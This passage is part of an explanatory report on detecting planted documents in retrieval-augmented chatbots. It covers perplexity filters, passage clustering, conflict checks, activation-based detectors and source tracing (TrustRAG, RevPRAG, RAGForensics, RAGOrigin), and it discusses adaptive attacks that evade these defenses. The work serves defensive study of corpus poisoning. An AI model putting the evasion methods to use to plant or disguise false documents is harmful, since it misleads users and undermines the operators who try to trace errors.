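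As with bixonimania, a useful control would be invented claims that resemble the propaganda but that nobody has published. If chatbots accepted 10 percent of the unpublished claims and 25 percent of the published ones, publication would account for about 15 points of the failure rate and other causes for the rest. Measuring the effect of data voids would also require varying the number of honest pages on a subject. NewsGuard, NPR and Alyukov's team report neither comparison.

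Without those controls, the data-void explanation has somewhat better support, because it accounts for both the pattern of Pravda links and Wack's findings. It also explains how one page about hot dogs could mislead chatbots while the Pravda network, which publishes millions of articles, got no links in the answers about widely debunked claims. Campaigns can still do harm, because they can publish on an obscure subject before any reliable source does.

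## Whether detection methods survive a deceiver who adapts

Audits of chatbots find errors only after they have been made. Search companies and model developers would rather flag planted documents before a chatbot relies on them, and several research teams report detectors that catch more than 95 percent of them. That figure means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine documents that a detector wrongly flags. It also matters whether the deceiver in the test knew how the detector worked, because real deceivers can read the teams' papers.

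### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is planted, and a detector flags 95 percent of planted documents and 2 percent of genuine ones. A collection of 100,000 documents then contains 100 planted documents and 99,900 genuine ones:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

share of alarms that are true = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5 percent

Only about 1 in 22 flagged documents is planted, so a company that deleted everything the detector flagged would lose about 21 genuine documents for each planted one it removed, and 5 planted documents would remain. For half the flagged documents to be planted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 percent.

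Laboratory tests often use a much higher share of planted text than a whole corpus contains. If half the documents in a test are planted, the same detector's alarms are correct 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02) ≈ 98 percent of the time, even though it would be almost useless for cleaning that corpus.

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Both would flag about 90 planted documents and 40 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of the documents flagged by both would be planted. But if both detectors react to unusual wording, they will tend to flag the same genuine documents.

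### Improbable wording

Some early attacks planted meaningless strings of words that search software ranked highly. A filter can catch these strings by their high perplexity, or unpredictability.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this filter on the more fluent texts of the PoisonedRAG attack. They measured the perplexity of 1,000 texts from each database, then flagged any retrieved text that scored higher than 90 percent of them. In one database of Wikipedia passages, the filter missed every planted text. In a database of web pages from Bing searches, it missed 56.4 percent and wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of the genuine texts. When the attacker had tuned the wording to the search software, the filter caught every planted text in the Bing database but also flagged 71.7 percent of the genuine ones.

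*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the perplexity of planted and genuine texts overlapped considerably, contrary to an earlier claim that the two differ markedly. Language models write most of the planted text in these experiments, and their prose is usually predictable, so its perplexity is low. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defense that examines only the surface of a text relies on features the attacker controls.

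### Clusters of similar passages

A forger who wants to fill a list of search results needs several passages about the same question. If one language model writes them all from similar instructions, they tend to resemble one another more than genuine passages do.

TrustRAG, a system built by Zhou, Lee and colleagues, looks for this resemblance. It represents the retrieved passages numerically, as search software does, and sorts them into two groups by similarity. If the passages in a group are suspiciously similar, it removes the group. It first checks how much wording they share, so that it doesn't discard a genuine passage grouped with a single planted one.

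A second stage compares the remaining passages with what the model learned in training. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer to a set of real Google queries.

| Share of passages planted | No defense | Clustering only | Clustering and comparison with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one passage) | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
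| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering worked well against groups of planted passages but poorly against a single one, which has nothing to cluster with. It also lowered accuracy from 71 to 65 percent when nothing was planted.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues then tested what they call an adaptive attack, making the planted passages more varied in meaning, logic and style. With the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral Nemo, the attack succeeded 8 percent of the time when every passage was planted, compared with 1 percent for the original planted passages. The defense still worked well, but these figures are for both stages together, so they don't show whether the clustering remained effective or the second stage made up for its failure.

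*SeCon-RAG* (2025), a later system, clusters documents across the whole database and excludes those too close to the center of a cluster. It also filters documents by meaning and checks for conflicts when the model answers. Clustering a whole database raises the base-rate problem again, because honest documents can also cluster tightly. Local newspapers, for example, often print the same agency report.

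### Contradictions with other knowledge

In TrustRAG's second stage, the model first writes down what it knows about the question. It then compares this with the retrieved passages, groups the statements that agree, and discards passages that seem irrelevant or malicious. Finally, it decides whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the passages. In tests that removed one component at a time, removing this conflict check reduced performance the most.

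The check worked partly because Llama could already answer many of the questions, including 70 percent of the Google queries, without any documents. But memory may not explain the whole result. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Llama answered only 38 percent correctly without documents, yet TrustRAG scored 67 percent even when every retrieved passage was planted. The model may have recalled more by writing down relevant facts first than by answering directly. If a model has learned nothing about an obscure dam, it still has little to compare with a false report about it.

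Misinformation detectors often search for outside evidence, which gives a deceiver a new target. In *Drifting Away from Truth* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when that evidence is fabricated. Their benchmark, DriftBench, contains 16,000 news items, each pairing an image with a text. In the fake items used for this test, the image and the text come from different news reports, so each may be accurate but the combination is misleading.

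The researchers tested three general models and three specialized detectors (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA). Each system used evidence from the web to judge whether an item was misinformation. The researchers first replaced the images with AI-generated variants meant to preserve their content, then added fabricated evidence that falsely supported or refuted the item.

| System | Accuracy with original images | With altered images | With altered images and fabricated evidence |
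|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Half the items were real, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Three systems did worse than that once the fabricated evidence was added. In one example, Claude correctly judged that a photograph of a horse did not belong with a caption about the trainer Nicky Henderson. After the researchers added an invented headline that matched the caption, Claude found no obvious contradiction.

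Li and colleagues conclude that specialized systems such as CMIE and LEMMA were more stable than general models. Their figures don't support this for LEMMA, which lost 27.0 points of accuracy, more than any other system, while SNIFFER lost only 3.2. The test placed the fabricated evidence among the search results, so it measures the effect of such evidence once a detector retrieves it, not how often a deceiver could get it there. The deceiver needed to know the claim being checked but nothing special about the detectors.

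### Single false details in mostly true text

A planted document may be accurate except for one detail. If a detector flags the whole document, an editor won't know what to correct, and a detector that averages over the text may miss the detail.

*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find the specific false words in fake news stories. It used 280 fakes, each paired with the real story it imitated. Paid writers wrote 240 of them, and the other 40 were celebrity stories that had circulated online. Two language specialists marked the shortest stretch of text that conveyed each falsehood, such as a changed price or an invented event.

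The researchers gave 15 models both versions of each story and asked them to mark the false parts of the fake one. Without a worked example in the prompt, the best model's F1 score was only 0.30 when its selection had to match the specialists' exactly and 0.43 when any overlap counted. The two specialists agreed with each other far more closely, scoring about 0.70 and 0.85 on a sample of the final data.

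Missed falsehoods seem to have been a bigger problem than false alarms. Models had particular trouble when one sentence contained several falsehoods, and they sometimes missed subtle changes, such as a fake story that called the Pizzagate conspiracy theory a "controversy" where the real one called it a "hoax". Some of the low scores are due to the strict task. The specialists also marked spelling errors, and models often selected a whole phrase where one word would have been enough.

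These results are sobering because the models were given the true story. Someone checking a planted document usually doesn't have the original. The writers of the fakes also had no detector to evade, so the test does not show how much worse the models would do against a forger who revised the false details to avoid detection.

### Traces in a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may differ when it answers from a planted passage, even if the passage looks normal. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) trained a detector on this difference. The researchers planted texts in a database and recorded the activity in every layer of a model at the last word or word fragment of its input, just before it began to answer. They labeled each recording by whether the model had given a correct answer from accurate passages or the attacker's answer from planted ones. A neural network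 then learned to place recordings with the same label close together. The detector gives a new answer the label of the most similar recording in a small set of labeled examples.

Across five models and three sets of questions, the detector caught between 97.0 and 99.9 percent of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 7.0 percent of correct ones, and up to 7.5 percent with other search software. It still caught at least 97 percent of poisoned answers when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which the operator of a commercial chatbot has but an outside user does not. All five models are old by current standards, and the largest had 13 billion parameters.

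It is less clear what the detector responds to. Tan and colleagues compared it with a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, that examines the retrieved text instead of internal activity. On Llama 3 8B, that classifier caught 94.6 to 97.7 percent of the attacks, with false-alarm rates of 1.8 to 7.0 percent. This suggests that the planted texts had recognizable features, and the model's internal activity may partly reflect those features rather than a signal that the answer is false.

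The two labels also leave out important cases. A genuine document can correctly contradict what a model learned in training, and an honest document can contain a mistake. If the detector responds to conflicts with the model's knowledge, it may flag the correct document and miss a lie about something the training didn't cover. Slocum and colleagues' probes for implanted beliefs likewise missed the most plausible falsehoods.

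Tan and colleagues did not test their method against a deceiver who knew it. They acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to adaptive attacks, and propose responding by adding more information to the detector. They also suggest collecting training examples as new attacks appear, but someone would first have to notice those attacks.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once a user reports a wrong answer, an operator can use RAGForensics, built by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, to search for the documents that caused it. RAGForensics retrieves the five texts most relevant to the user's question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce the reported answer. It removes those that are and retrieves replacements until it has five texts that the model has not flagged.

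This greatly reduces the base-rate problem, because the system examines only a few texts that are likely to include the planted ones. In tests with 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three databases, the system missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the genuine ones. A simpler method, asking the model which passages it had used for its answer, missed between 17 and 33 percent of the PoisonedRAG texts.

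The team also tested two attacks by a deceiver with full knowledge of the system. One was meant to mislead the judging model about the purpose of a planted text, and the other to make planted texts look harmless. The disguised texts were still effective, producing the attacker's answer between 40 and 98 percent of the time when there was no defense. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4.3 percent of the genuine ones.

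That is a much better test than most detectors have faced, but it was not conclusive. Five months later, a team with several of the same members reported in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between a planted text and the false answer. Researchers who design both a defense and the attacks on it may overlook a weakness that a determined opponent would find.

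Their new system, RAGOrigin, doesn't depend on a model's judgment of a text's purpose. It first divides the database into batches, starting with the texts most similar to the question, and has the model answer from each batch separately. It stops when half the batches no longer produce the wrong answer, which usually leaves a few dozen texts to examine. Each one gets a score:

score = (similarity to the question + relevance to the question + influence on the answer) / 3

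The similarity comes from the search software. A second language model measures relevance by calculating how well the text predicts the words of the question, and influence by calculating how probable the text makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean so that it can average the three. A text with values of 1.5, 1.2 and 2.1 would score 1.6. RAGOrigin then divides the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and flags the high-scoring one.

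Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets and 15 attacks, and report high accuracy with few false positives or false negatives. They report that it also withstood the three attacks designed to evade it. But RAGOrigin always sorts texts into two groups, so it will flag some even when none are planted. An operator must therefore first establish that a planted text caused the wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the suspect texts and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, the model probably learned it in training.

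Neither system determines whether an answer is false. RAGForensics instructs its judging model to ignore whether the reported answer is correct, so if someone reported a true answer as false, the system would flag the genuine documents supporting it. An operator therefore has to verify each complaint before deleting anything. Tracing also doesn't help users who have already been misled, and it can't begin unless someone notices the error. For example, very few users would know enough about the Tarnholt Dam to report a false answer about gate 3.

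### The Tarnholt file

None of these teams tested their methods on a layered deception like the Tarnholt file, so the table shows what those methods would probably find in that file.

| Method | What it could expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable wording | Clumsy phrasing in the article or interview | All the false documents, if they are fluent |
| Clustering | The resemblance between the newsletter and the article | The log page and interview, which are different kinds of text |
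| Comparison with the other documents or the model's knowledge | Careless discrepancies in dates or details | The shared story, which is consistent and concerns an obscure dam |
| Search for false details | The jammed gate, if a reliable account is available for comparison | The same detail, if there is no such account |
| Internal activity | An answer that conflicts with what the model knows | A false answer about a dam it knows nothing about |
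| Tracing | The article, newsletter and log page, after someone reports the answer as wrong | Who invented the story and who copied it |

The filter for improbable wording could even make the genuine reservoir table look more suspicious than the forged article, because tables of measurements and terse log entries are hard to predict word by word.

None of the methods checks whether Dr. Solvik exists. Tracing might flag her interview if the interview leads the model to the false answer, but it would also flag a real engineer's interview that did the same. The reservoir table is even harder to detect because its figures are correct.

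Clustering and tracing would also treat the newsletter's writer like the forger, although he only copied what he read. That is acceptable if the aim is to stop the model from repeating the story, but not if an operator wants to ban dishonest sources. Copy detection could show that the newsletter was copied from the article without implying that its writer meant to deceive anyone.

### Which signals are costly to remove

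A deceiver can easily remove unusual wording and repetition, because a language model can produce fluent and varied text in seconds. In the MisBelief experiments, a single round of automated revision made fabricated evidence much more convincing. But revision doesn't defeat every filter, as Graf and colleagues found when they tried to get planted comments past the filters for a training corpus. Simple filters still stop careless deceivers, so they are worth having, but a document that passes them deserves little extra trust.

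The main strength of tracing is that a planted document's influence on the answer is harder to remove, since the document works only if it leads the model toward the false claim. But honest documents also lead a model toward the claims they support, so influence is evidence of deception only when someone knows the answer is wrong. A deceiver can also spread the influence over several true fragments, as in the experiments with Twitter rumors, so that no single document appears responsible.

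We are less certain how hard it would be for a deceiver to remove the traces in a model's internal activity. A deceiver usually cannot observe this activity in a commercial model, but that offers little protection if similar models are publicly available. Until someone tests RevPRAG against a deceiver who knows how it works, its high detection rate applies only to deceivers who are not trying to evade it.

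Agreement with independent records is the hardest signal to fake. The Tarnholt forger can rewrite the log page in minutes, but to make other records of the river match it, he would also have to change the downstream gauge's readings, the copies held by other agencies, and any records of flooding along the banks. Each additional record has a different owner, and changing one may make it contradict another. Knowing exactly how the check works helps him little, because he would still need access to the records.

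The check also takes the defender considerable work. Someone has to find the relevant records, confirm that they are independent, and work out what they should show if the claim were true. The knowledge graph used to screen medical answers provides some of this information in advance, but nobody maintains one for every dam. For many obscure claims, no suitable record exists. A forger who chose a less dramatic story, such as a gate that jammed for two minutes, would leave no discrepancy in the river gauge readings.
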